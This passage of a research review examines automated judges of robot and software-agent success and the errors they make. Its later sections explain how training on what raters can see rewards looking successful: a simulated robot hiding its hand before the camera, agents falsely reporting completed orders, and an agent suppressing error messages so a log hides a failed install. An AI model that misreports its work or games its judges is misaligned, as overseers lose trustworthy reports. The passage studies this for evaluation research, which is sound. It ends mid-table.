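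Small differences in the table mean little. When the team ran Gemma again for a follow-up experiment, it scored 0.80 instead of 0.70 on the RoboArena recordings and 0.61 instead of 0.58 on assembly. With only 124 assembly attempts, the margin of error there is about nine percentage points either way. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly in the main comparison, but that is not a hard limit. Even a judge that scored 0.69 would be of little use for scoring an assembly robot.

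### Specialised judges away from home

Navasardyan and colleagues tested all five robot failure detectors against the general models they were trained from, using the same prompts and inputs, and none scored higher on average. Guardian and FailSense scored almost the same as their starting models (0.627 against 0.629, and 0.503 against 0.506). RoboFAC-7B scored four points lower, RoboReward-8B nearly six and ViFailback-8B nearly nine.

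Two of the sources come from Guardian's own developers, and on those it scored 0.74 and 0.85, while its starting model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and the starting model 0.64. The extra training seems to have made Guardian better at recognizing failures in its developers' two collections but somewhat worse at judging other recordings. Extra training doesn't always help on a project's own recordings, though. RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53 on recordings from its own project, below its starting model's 0.68.

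The class balance reconciles that low score with RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy of 80.6%, which is only about ten rollouts better than answering "failure" every time. The published test used 960 failures and 244 successes. Applying the model's results on FailBench's balanced sample, where it rejected every failure but accepted just 2 of 30 successes, to that mix gives

(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 0.811

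This is within half a percentage point of 80.6%. The same behaviour therefore explains both the impressive figure and the poor one.

The test set published with ViFailback has the same problem, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Answering "failure" every time would score 89.0%, and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.0%. Readers can quickly make the same comparison for any published accuracy if the paper gives the number of successes and failures.

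### Visible motion and physical contact

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy depends more on the evidence a verdict requires than on the robot or the type of task. The best judges are often right when success can be seen from which object moved and where it ended up, but they are close to guessing when it depends on whether the gripper is holding something or a part is fully seated.

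The main numerical evidence comes from the assembly recordings, in which three cameras filmed people steering a robot arm to fit and remove parts on a standard board. The thirteen judges averaged 0.52 on these recordings. In a shot of the whole workspace, the outcome is visible only in the few dozen pixels around the part. Cropping the picture to that region raised Gemini 3 Flash's mean score by about two points. By contrast, in a source that records a robot moving objects from one bin to another, 61 of the 67 failures were attempts that ran out of time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on that source, but Gemma scored only 0.67.

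The explanation is plausible and fits the geometry of a peg that stops two millimetres short, but the paper's abstract states it more firmly than its appendix does. Nobody labeled the 2,197 attempts by the kind of evidence they require, and the appendix presents the distinction as an impression from the examples the team looked at. The assembly source also differs in other ways. Its parts are small, and a judge may need to know how the board works, as Navasardyan and colleagues point out. In the easiest source, all the failures are mistakes people made on purpose. The scores show that judges did badly on this kind of assembly, but they don't establish why.

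### How a judge arrives at a wrong verdict

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and FailBench examines some of the reasoning behind wrong verdicts, mostly Gemma's. This review followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and has no claimed statistical support, so the patterns it found are leads for further testing.

The most common pattern was for Gemma to express a doubt in its reasoning and still answer "success". In one recording, a toy lies at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning did not settle whether the toy was inside or only at the edge, but its answer was "success". In another, Gemma treated the lack of evidence that a stack had failed as proof that it had succeeded. A human rater with the same doubt could answer "cannot tell", but the benchmark offers only two answers.

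Gemma's reasoning sometimes described things that were not there. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. The verification step in Gemma's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another recording, with three camera angles, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one angle but were plainly still on the table from the other two, and the model relied on the misleading view. It also passed attempts that looked right without completing the task, such as one in which the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway.

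Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so the errors are unlikely to have come from too little deliberation. The difference does not show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because hard cases probably produce both more text and more errors. Testing that would require having Gemma judge the same attempts with different limits on reasoning.

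The source that contains only failures gives a rough check on the judges' tendency to call attempts successful. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 failures, Gemma accepted 8, and RoboReward-8B accepted all 30. RoboFAC-7B accepted none, as expected, since it rarely accepts any attempt.

### High scores on familiar ground

Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recorded attempts, including sessions with the SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm. RoboJev scored 95.2% on 268 attempts from other sessions with the same arm. The general model he built it from scored 88.1% on the same pictures, so training on this arm added about seven points. On 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots, RoboJev scored 78.2% and the general model 79.4%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the gain carried over to those attempts.

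RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate on unfamiliar robots. They differed from the actual share of successes by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and about 15 points on the unfamiliar robots, where they were often too low. Chen built and tested the model alone, and he acknowledges that he looked at the test sets while developing it. He published every prediction, so others can check his arithmetic, but the test was not independent.

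A second strong result comes from *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Thea, a system that judges a robot's actions while the robot is working. A language model directs the robot, and a separate VLM checks each action. The VLM receives the current camera images and a written description of how the world should look after the action, but not the language model's own account of what it did. The VLM answers "success", "failure" or "still in progress".

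To test this evaluator, the team took 90 moments from recordings of three quite different robots: 30 after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 from the middle of an action. Two people labeled each moment separately after watching the whole recording, then settled their disagreements. The evaluator was right on 84 of the 90 moments (93.3%). It recognized every success but misclassified 2 failures and 4 unfinished actions as successes. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

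All six errors were false successes, which end an action too early or prevent a retry the robot needed. Wang and colleagues work out how much depends on this. Suppose that a step succeeds with probability p, the evaluator is right with probability α, and the robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure. An attempt ends in a recognised success with probability pα and leads to a retry with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. With up to k attempts, the chance of ending the step in a recognised success is

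pα(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = pα(1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

For p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and five attempts, the formula gives a success rate of 0.98 per step and 0.91 for a five-step task. A robot that never checks its work completes the same task only 33% of the time. If the evaluator guesses (α = 0.5), the success rate per step never exceeds 0.8, however many retries the robot gets. The formula assumes that every retry is as likely to work as the first attempt and that the evaluator errs equally often in both directions. The evaluator here errs more often in one direction than the other, but using its measured error rates for finished attempts only raises the five-step result to 0.92.

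*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind judged progress with 57.4% accuracy. The model works from video instead of still pictures, and it had to place each frame in one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the levels were equally common. Attempts that are 39% and 41% complete belong to different levels, so some of the errors may be very small, and the score may make the model sound weaker than it is.

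Results were better for finding the moment when something happens, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of just under a second. Both figures come from the developer. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, includes an example prompt that uses this ability to check completion by asking for the second at which the robot finished the task, or for an answer that it never did. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rules out use in healthcare, transport and other safety-critical work.

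### Why the high and low figures can both be true

Training on recordings similar to the test recordings explains part of the gap between these results and FailBench's 0.77. RoboJev's score on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories is almost the same as the best FailBench mean, and Guardian lost its lead when it was tested on recordings from outside its own collections.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because general models also do well on the SO-101. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the same 268 attempts with only four frames per attempt, and Chen's data do not show that RoboJev is reliably better. Those attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's fourteen sources, and the best score there in the main comparison was 0.78.

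The two tests used different models and selected attempts from the collection differently. Chen's attempts came from seven policies. Navasardyan and colleagues kept only the policy with the highest success rate and balanced successes and failures within each task. A weak policy often fails in obvious ways, such as never reaching the object, while a good one is more likely to fail at the last moment. Neither paper separates the effect of better models from that of easier failures, but a judge's accuracy on one robot's failures does little to predict its accuracy on another's.

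Accuracy also depends on the evidence the judge is given. Wang and colleagues' robots mainly picked objects up and carried them somewhere, and the evaluator had a written description of the expected result of every action. Both made judging easier than deciding whether a connector has clicked into place with only the instruction to go on. Chen's 135 clearly labeled hobbyist and laboratory videos were easier still to judge, because a person had already decided that each one showed the outcome. RoboJev and the newest general models judged 93% to 94% of them correctly.

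### Tests of newer models

FailBench's scores may understate what current models can do, because its best judge dates from 2025 and GPT-4o is older still. Chen's comparison is the closest thing to an update, but it gave the newest general models only four frames, while RoboJev and its starting model received at least ten.

| Judge | Familiar arm (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar laboratories (459 attempts) |
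|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Only RoboJev was "familiar" with the arm, since the other models had no special training on it. These models still scored 9 to 18 points lower on the other laboratories' recordings, which suggests that the recordings themselves are harder to judge. More frames might have helped the models. On this evidence, newer models are not yet reliable judges across different robots, though nobody has published their scores on FailBench's assembly recordings, which would be the best test of progress.

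Spelling out the success criterion may help more than changing the model. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,500 rollouts of 65 kinds of action in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated tasks. A leading VLM agreed with the human labels on 86.1% of them. The paper's own system, also called PROVE, agreed on 96.8%, removing more than three-quarters of the disagreements. It first turns the instruction into a list of conditions, using the opening scene, a picture of the target object and a generated picture of the goal. It then checks the recording against the list, never using the generated picture as evidence. Agreement rates depend on the mix of successes and failures, and the comparison comes from the team that built the system.

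Judges score much lower when they have to classify the outcome. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked four VLMs to classify what had happened in 200 rollouts from each of three policies. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the predecessor of ER 2, had the best average, 51.6%, and no model scored above about 63% on any one policy. Classifying an outcome is harder than answering yes or no, so these scores can't be compared with FailBench's.

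When the gripper had touched nothing, models often reported that it had made contact and tried to grasp an object. Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. FailBench describes the same weakness with physical contact in an unrelated set of recordings.

Camera-based judges can also underestimate success. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified more than half of one policy's successful rollouts as failed grasps. RoboJev's probabilities of success were too low on unfamiliar robots, and RoboFAC-7B rejected almost everything. The errors of AutoEval's classifier and Wang and colleagues' evaluator, however, were mainly or entirely failures judged as successes. A camera-based judge's success rate may therefore be too high or too low, and readers need its recall and specificity on similar rollouts to tell which.

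## Judging software agents from screenshots, recordings and logs

Screenshots reproduce the screen exactly, without the bad lighting or blocked views that can affect camera footage of a robot, and a log lists every click and keystroke. Many judges also receive the accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, fields and labels on a page. But success may depend on something the screen never shows, such as whether an order is in a web shop's database. A setting can also look switched on before the program has saved it.

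Most software agents are language models that write out their reasoning before each action and report at the end what they did. Judges often get to read this account, which a robot arm doesn't provide, but it can be false, as when a web agent states that it has placed an order when it hasn't.

Sometimes whether a task is complete depends on what the user wanted, which the computer may not record. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents requests such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent had to find the restaurant in the user's history and ask for the time and the number of guests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria that concerned only the required actions, such as making a reservation. It met every criterion, including those about the user's wishes, on 47.7% of the tasks. A confirmation page doesn't show whether the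 user wanted that table at that hour, so the benchmark's judge also received the user's profile and the intended details.

### Model judges and written rules

Benchmarks for web agents have mostly relied on rules, which are short programs that compare the agent's answer, the final web address or the page content with what the task's author expected. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, compared such rules and twelve model judges with expert labels on 1,302 rollouts of web tasks by four agents. The six experts looked at the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. A second expert also labeled each of one agent's rollouts, and the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

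The most precise model judge was GPT-4o with the accessibility tree of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the rollouts it accepted were failures, and its recall was 83.1%. Rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but found only 55.9% of the true successes. For example, an agent asked to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule rejected this answer because it accepted only the park's name.

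The two kinds of error pull success rates in opposite directions, as the results on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, so it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking. An equal overestimate for every agent would have left the order unchanged. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, because they missed more of GPT-4o's successes. Two automatic methods can therefore agree with each other and still rank agents differently from experts.

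Some of the judge's errors came from overlooking part of the instruction. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart, reported that it had found it, and stopped without buying it, but the judge ruled that the agent had bought the cereal.

### Fewer false successes, more missed ones

Newer models wrongly report success far less often on these tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four generative judges, which write out their verdicts, on 292 of the AgentRewardBench rollouts. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. The table also includes Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and writes no text. The published percentages fit 92 successes and 200 failures, a true success rate of 31.5%. These totals, with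 the percentages, give each judge's counts and the success rate it would report.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False successes | Missed successes | Reported success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 6 | 42 | 19.2% | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 4 | 60 | 12.3% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 14 | 32 | 25.3% | 0.918 |
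| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 17 | 34 | 25.7% | 0.907 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 43 | 11 | 42.5% | 0.887 |

Raising the threshold of any judge that returns a probability can increase its precision but lowers its recall. Kev-4B at its usual threshold of 0.5 resembles the judges of 2025. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88.0% to 29.3%. GPT-5.6 had a recall of 65.2% at that precision, so it is better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter.

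It is less clear how much judges have improved since 2025. Lù and colleagues scored each judge at a single threshold, so part of the gain in precision may come only from stricter verdicts. Subramanian's test also differed from theirs. His judges saw no screenshots, read at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and assessed a different mix of tasks. He also left out rollouts that the experts had marked "unsure".

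The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false success costs F, a missed success costs M, and the judge gives a rollout a probability p of being a success. If that probability is accurate, accepting the rollout has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and rejecting it has an expected cost of pM. Accepting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false success and a missed success do equal harm, a judge should accept a run as successful when the probability that it succeeded is above 0.5. If a false success does nine times as much harm, the threshold should be 0.9. Someone who collects rollouts for another agent to imitate can usually discard some good ones without much harm. Missed successes do more harm when an agent acts on the verdict, because an agent that is wrongly told its order failed may place a second one.

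Failures marked as successes and successes marked as failures cancel out in a published success rate if there are equally many of each. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest precision in the table, but using it as the judge would give a success rate of 19% for agents that succeed almost a third of the time, unless the evaluator corrects for its known errors.

### Thirty judges of phone agents

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) made thirty judges by pairing each of five models with each of six ways of presenting a rollout. The 931 rollouts came from four agents using 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labeled each rollout independently, with an average pairwise agreement of 88.4%, and settled disagreements by discussion. About half of the rollouts (53%) were successes, so accuracy is a fair measure of the judges.

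Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 90.9%. It used the simplest design, in which the judge is given the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread over the rollout. GPT-5-mini was the least accurate, at 76.4%, when it was given only the last screen and a list of the elements on it, but it reached 90.8% with the simplest design. The missing screenshots probably explain much of the gap, although the two designs also use different prompts.

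The best judge's accuracy is higher than the agreement between two students. This doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because its accuracy is measured against the final labels, which should be more reliable than one student's first verdicts. The same applies to the classifier in the surgical study.

More screenshots did not always help. Using about the same amount of computation, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time when given 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% when given 192 very small ones.

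Precision was a poor measure of these judges' quality. The worst judge had a precision of 90.5%, higher than the best judge's 87.6%, but it recognised only 61.9% of the successes, while the best recognised 96.3%. The team also measured how closely each judge's ranking of agents matched the ranking from human labels. Across the thirty judges, the closeness of this match had a correlation of 0.87 with balanced accuracy and 0.00 with precision.

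With GPT-5-mini as the judge, at least four of the five designs taken from earlier benchmarks gave the wrong verdict on 48 rollouts, 30 of which were missed successes. The most common cause was relying on the last screen when the evidence of completion had appeared earlier. In seven cases the screenshots did not show the change. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78 such rollouts, 71 of them false successes. It often accepted half-finished work or overlooked a condition, for example that the parking lot had to be the nearest one. Both models also accepted screens that looked right without checking the answer on them.

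Rule-based checks performed much better here than on the web. AndroidWorld, one of the six sources, has scripts that inspect the phone's state after the agent stops, and their results matched the human labels on 94.6% of the rollouts. The term "rule-based" covers both matching the wording of an answer and reading the state of a device, so the term alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

Wang, Gu and colleagues then trained a phone agent four times, each time with a different source of reward. The agent completed 54.6% of the easy AndroidWorld tasks when trained on rewards from the scripts, and 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% when trained on rewards from three model judges. The scripts had an advantage because they also did the final scoring. The two weaker judges were equally accurate, but one had a precision of 93.7% and the other 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge peaked slightly higher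 during training, but the two agents were level on the full set of tasks at the end. This is weak evidence that false successes harm training more than missed ones do.

### Judging the whole run or each step

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone that holds a fictional user's messages, bookings and bank records. GPT-5.4 Mini judged each rollout from all its screenshots, its actions and the agent's final answer. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 89% of 128 rollouts, with a kappa of 0.77. The sample size leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way in the agreement rate. All 128 rollouts came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, so the rate may not hold for agents that fail in other ways.

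The team also tried a judge that looked at each screenshot separately. Each task had a list of criteria, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot passed it. This judge's kappa was between 0.51 and 0.61. It was more lenient than the judge that saw the whole rollout, wrongly marking 188 criteria as met, compared with 79.

The "any one screenshot" rule makes this likely. If a judge wrongly passes a criterion on 1% of screenshots, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 screenshots is

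1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The rule also gives credit for something the agent did and later undid.

Step-by-step judging works better when the judge can see the whole rollout. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, checks only the end result, for example by comparing the finished file with a reference. An agent scores zero whether it fails at the first of ten stages or the ninth. A final-state check can also pass an agent that reached the right result by forbidden means. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

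The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with the most reasoning, received each rollout in a single request. It was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. It was much weaker on the other questions. Its score for feasibility was 61.9, against 91.6 for people, and for progress it was 74.7, against 94.1. (These are macro-F1 scores, which give "yes" and "no" equal weight even if one of them is rare.)

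More reasoning did not help GPT-5.6 Sol judge feasibility. The human judges called the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. Feasibility can be a matter of opinion, since a menu option that seems to be missing may just be hidden in a submenu. The human judges also agreed less on feasibility than on completion.

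Step-by-step judging shows where an agent went wrong, but it doesn't replace a check of the final state. The labels describe recorded steps, so a person and a model can agree that the agent saved a file when the file was never written to disk. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld, but the difference doesn't measure how lenient final-state scoring is, because the OSWorld-Pro tasks are longer and involve more programs.

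### One form, several verdicts

Suppose an agent has to submit an expense claim on a company website. It fills in the form, clicks "Submit" and reports that it has submitted the claim. The last screenshot shows the completed form, but the company's database has no record of the claim, perhaps because the connection dropped. The table shows what different judges would probably conclude.

| Judge | Evidence | Likely verdict |
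|---|---|---|
| Rule that searches the agent's answer for "submitted" | The word is there | Success |
| Model that reads the actions and the agent's account | A click on "Submit" and a claim that it worked | Success |
| Model that sees only the last screenshot | A completed form without a confirmation | Success or failure |
| Human rater or model with the full recording | The form looks the same before and after the click | Failure or "cannot tell" |
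| Step-by-step judge | The agent filled in the fields, but nothing shows that the claim went through | Partial credit |
| Database query | No record | Failure |

The first two judges are wrong because their evidence comes from the agent. A click on "Submit" shows that the agent tried to submit the claim, and the report shows what it wrote and perhaps believed. The last screenshot could also mislead a judge. If the claim had gone through and the website had then cleared the form for the next one, a judge that saw only the empty form would probably miss the success.

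A careful human rater with access to the website would open the list of submitted claims, as the experts in AgentRewardBench could. The database query automates this check, but it can also be wrong. It misses a real success if it runs before the website has finished saving, and it accepts a claim for the wrong amount if it only checks that some record exists.

### The agent's own account

Showing a judge the agent's reasoning can make the judge less reliable, mainly by making it more lenient. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.

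A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when given the final screenshot and 60.7% when given neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree. This suggests that it based most of its verdicts on the agent's actions and reasoning.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's reasoning can raise its judged success rate while its true success rate stays almost the same. The most detailed measurements come from questions about images, not from agents at work. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. Each answer came either alone or with a supporting explanation.

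On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain one. They also rejected fewer of the correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong, and did not clearly help them tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the gain on correct answers nearly offset the loss on wrong ones. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without.

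The phone benchmark seems to show the opposite. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's did not change. Some gain is plausible, because a truthful account can fill in what happened between screenshots. But these figures measure accuracy, and Cai and colleagues' results show that a judge can accept many more failures as successes while its accuracy barely changes.

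A judge that can check the real outcome may still be misled by false statements about it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected the files and confirmed that the work was correct, but still marked it as failed after reading a false statement that an expert had found it wrong. The paper classes this case as hallucination.

When the screenshots and the state of the program are enough to decide, the simplest precaution is to leave out the agent's account of what it did. The robot evaluator in Thea worked without one. Cai and colleagues told judges to be cautious, or had them answer the question themselves first, and found that neither helped consistently. If a judge needs the account to follow a long task, researchers can run the judge with and without the account on the same labeled rollouts and compare how many failed rollouts the judge accepts.

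## Why training on a partial view rewards looking successful

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, includes a short animation of a simulated robot that only appeared to grasp objects. It held its hand between the objects and the camera, which it had learned to do from people who judged its attempts on video. Software agents can mislead a judge with a false report, but this robot made no report, and the video alone misled the raters.

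The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, so that a hand well in front of an object would no longer appear to touch it. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures for how often raters accepted the pose before or after the change.

### How raters' choices become a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, but the grasping robot appears only in OpenAI's post. The policy attempts the task, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its attempts, and a reward model learns to predict the person's choices. The model's predictions use the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total predicted reward as its strength. The policy then trains on the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900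 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

A reward learned from video can cover only what raters see. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters can't see torque in a clip. They also told raters to judge only events they saw in the clip. That discourages guessing, but a rater who follows the rule won't consider what the hand might be hiding. Raters could also answer "can't tell", which excluded the comparison from the training data, but a rater who thinks she sees a grasp has no reason to choose that answer.

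More comparisons would have reinforced the mistake, because raters approved when they saw the hand in front of the object. More comparisons do help when the reward model predicts the raters' preferences incorrectly. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, and the policy sometimes learned to play Pong by keeping rallies going endlessly instead of scoring. Raters who see such rallies can mark them down, which corrects the reward model.

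This happens if some of the policy's random movements end with the hand in front of the object and raters choose those clips. The policy doesn't need to intend to deceive or have any notion of a camera or a rater.

### A pose that earns more than a real attempt

Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot's honest attempts at grasping succeed 60% of the time. Raters pass 95% of the real grasps and 10% of the failures they can see. If each pass earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns on average

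0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

The robot can also adopt a pose in which its hand hides the gap between its fingers and the object. The robot grasps nothing in this pose, but raters pass it 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.80.

Suppose the robot makes an honest attempt nine times out of ten and poses once. Its average reward is 0.629. Many training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average. Here the pose is 0.171 above it and an honest attempt is 0.019 below, so the pose becomes more common. If this continues until the robot only poses, the raters' pass rate will rise to 80% while the true success rate falls to zero.

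Raters don't have to catch every pose to prevent this. Training favours the pose only while its pass rate is above 0.61, so rejecting four in ten would be enough. That threshold depends on the robot's skill, because honest attempts that succeed a share q of the time earn an average reward of 0.10 + 0.85q. A beginner that succeeds 10% of the time earns 0.185, so raters would have to reject more than four poses in five before training favoured honest attempts. If the pose passes 80% of the time, honest attempts earn more only once they succeed more than 82% of the time. The pose therefore has its biggest advantage early in training.

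As with the pegs wedged beside the hole, testing the raters before training would give little warning, because rollouts from that stage would contain few or no poses.

The arithmetic assumes that the robot comes across the pose. If random movements rarely lead to it, the robot may get good at real grasps first.

### The return as it looks to the rater

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach used in the 2017 work and later in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

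Let s now stand for a whole rollout, a sequence of states, which the observation function O turns into the sequence of observations O(s) that the rater sees. Several rollouts may produce the same observations, so the rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability she gives to each possible rollout s′ after seeing O(s). The return G(s) is the total reward that the rollout really deserves. The rater can judge only the average return under her belief:

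G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′

For example, let the return be 1 if the robot holds the object and 0 if it doesn't. If the rater thinks it 80% likely that the hand she sees is holding the object, G_obs is 0.8 in both cases. When the hand is empty, she overestimates the return by 0.8. When it holds the object, she underestimates it by 0.2. In general, the two errors are

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
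- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Now average everything over the rollouts that a policy produces. Let J be its true average return and J_obs its average return as it looks to the rater. Then

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Training on the rater's choices pushes up J_obs, the rater's estimate of how well the policy performs. A policy can raise J_obs by doing the task better, by making the rater overestimate its performance more, or by making her underestimate it less.

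Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad outcome. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than a reference policy's, and "overjustification" if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower than the reference policy's. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting with her adviser going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

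Their theorem compares a policy that is truly the best but doesn't look best to the rater with one that looks best but isn't. The best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so by the equation above, its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger. This means that its overestimation error is higher, its underestimation error is lower, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

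The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The same state always produces the same observation.
- The rater is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she usually prefers the rollout with the higher expected return under her belief, and does so more reliably the larger the difference.
- The system receives unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs.
- The observations depend only on the state of the world, so the agent can't influence the rater by telling her what it did.

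Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real raters are not rational in this sense. They consider the assumption generous and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The rater also doesn't know which policy she is judging. If she knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear.

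The definitions are broader than their names suggest. In the grasping example, raters reject 5% of the real grasps, which gives honest attempts an average underestimation error of 0.03. The pose has no underestimation error, because it never produces a real grasp for raters to reject. It therefore counts as both overjustification and deceptive inflation, even though it gives the raters no useful information. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the errors will be.

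### An error message that never reaches the log

In the paper's main example, a software agent must install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general calculations. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with error messages shown, or try with them suppressed. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failure with the messages suppressed produces the same log as stopping after the drivers.

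The return is 1 for the drivers alone, 11 if CUDA works too, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails openly. If it fails and the agent hides the failure, the return is −4 − r, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. The symbol p_H stands for the rater's suspicion. When the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks with probability p_H that the agent hid a failure, and with probability 1 − p_H that it stopped. To her, this log is worth

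(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

An open failure is worth −4 to her. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it when 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

Here r is how much more a rater minds a hidden failure than an open one. With r = 1, she rewards hiding a failure unless she is more than 83% sure that the log hides one. With r = 5, that threshold falls to 50%. With r = 0, she rewards hiding unless she is certain.

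The next table shows the true average return of each choice and the average return as it appears to the rater. It uses r = 1 and two sets of values that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After installing the drivers | CUDA works 50% of the time, p_H = 0.5: true | Looks like | CUDA works 10% of the time, p_H = 0.9: true | Looks like |
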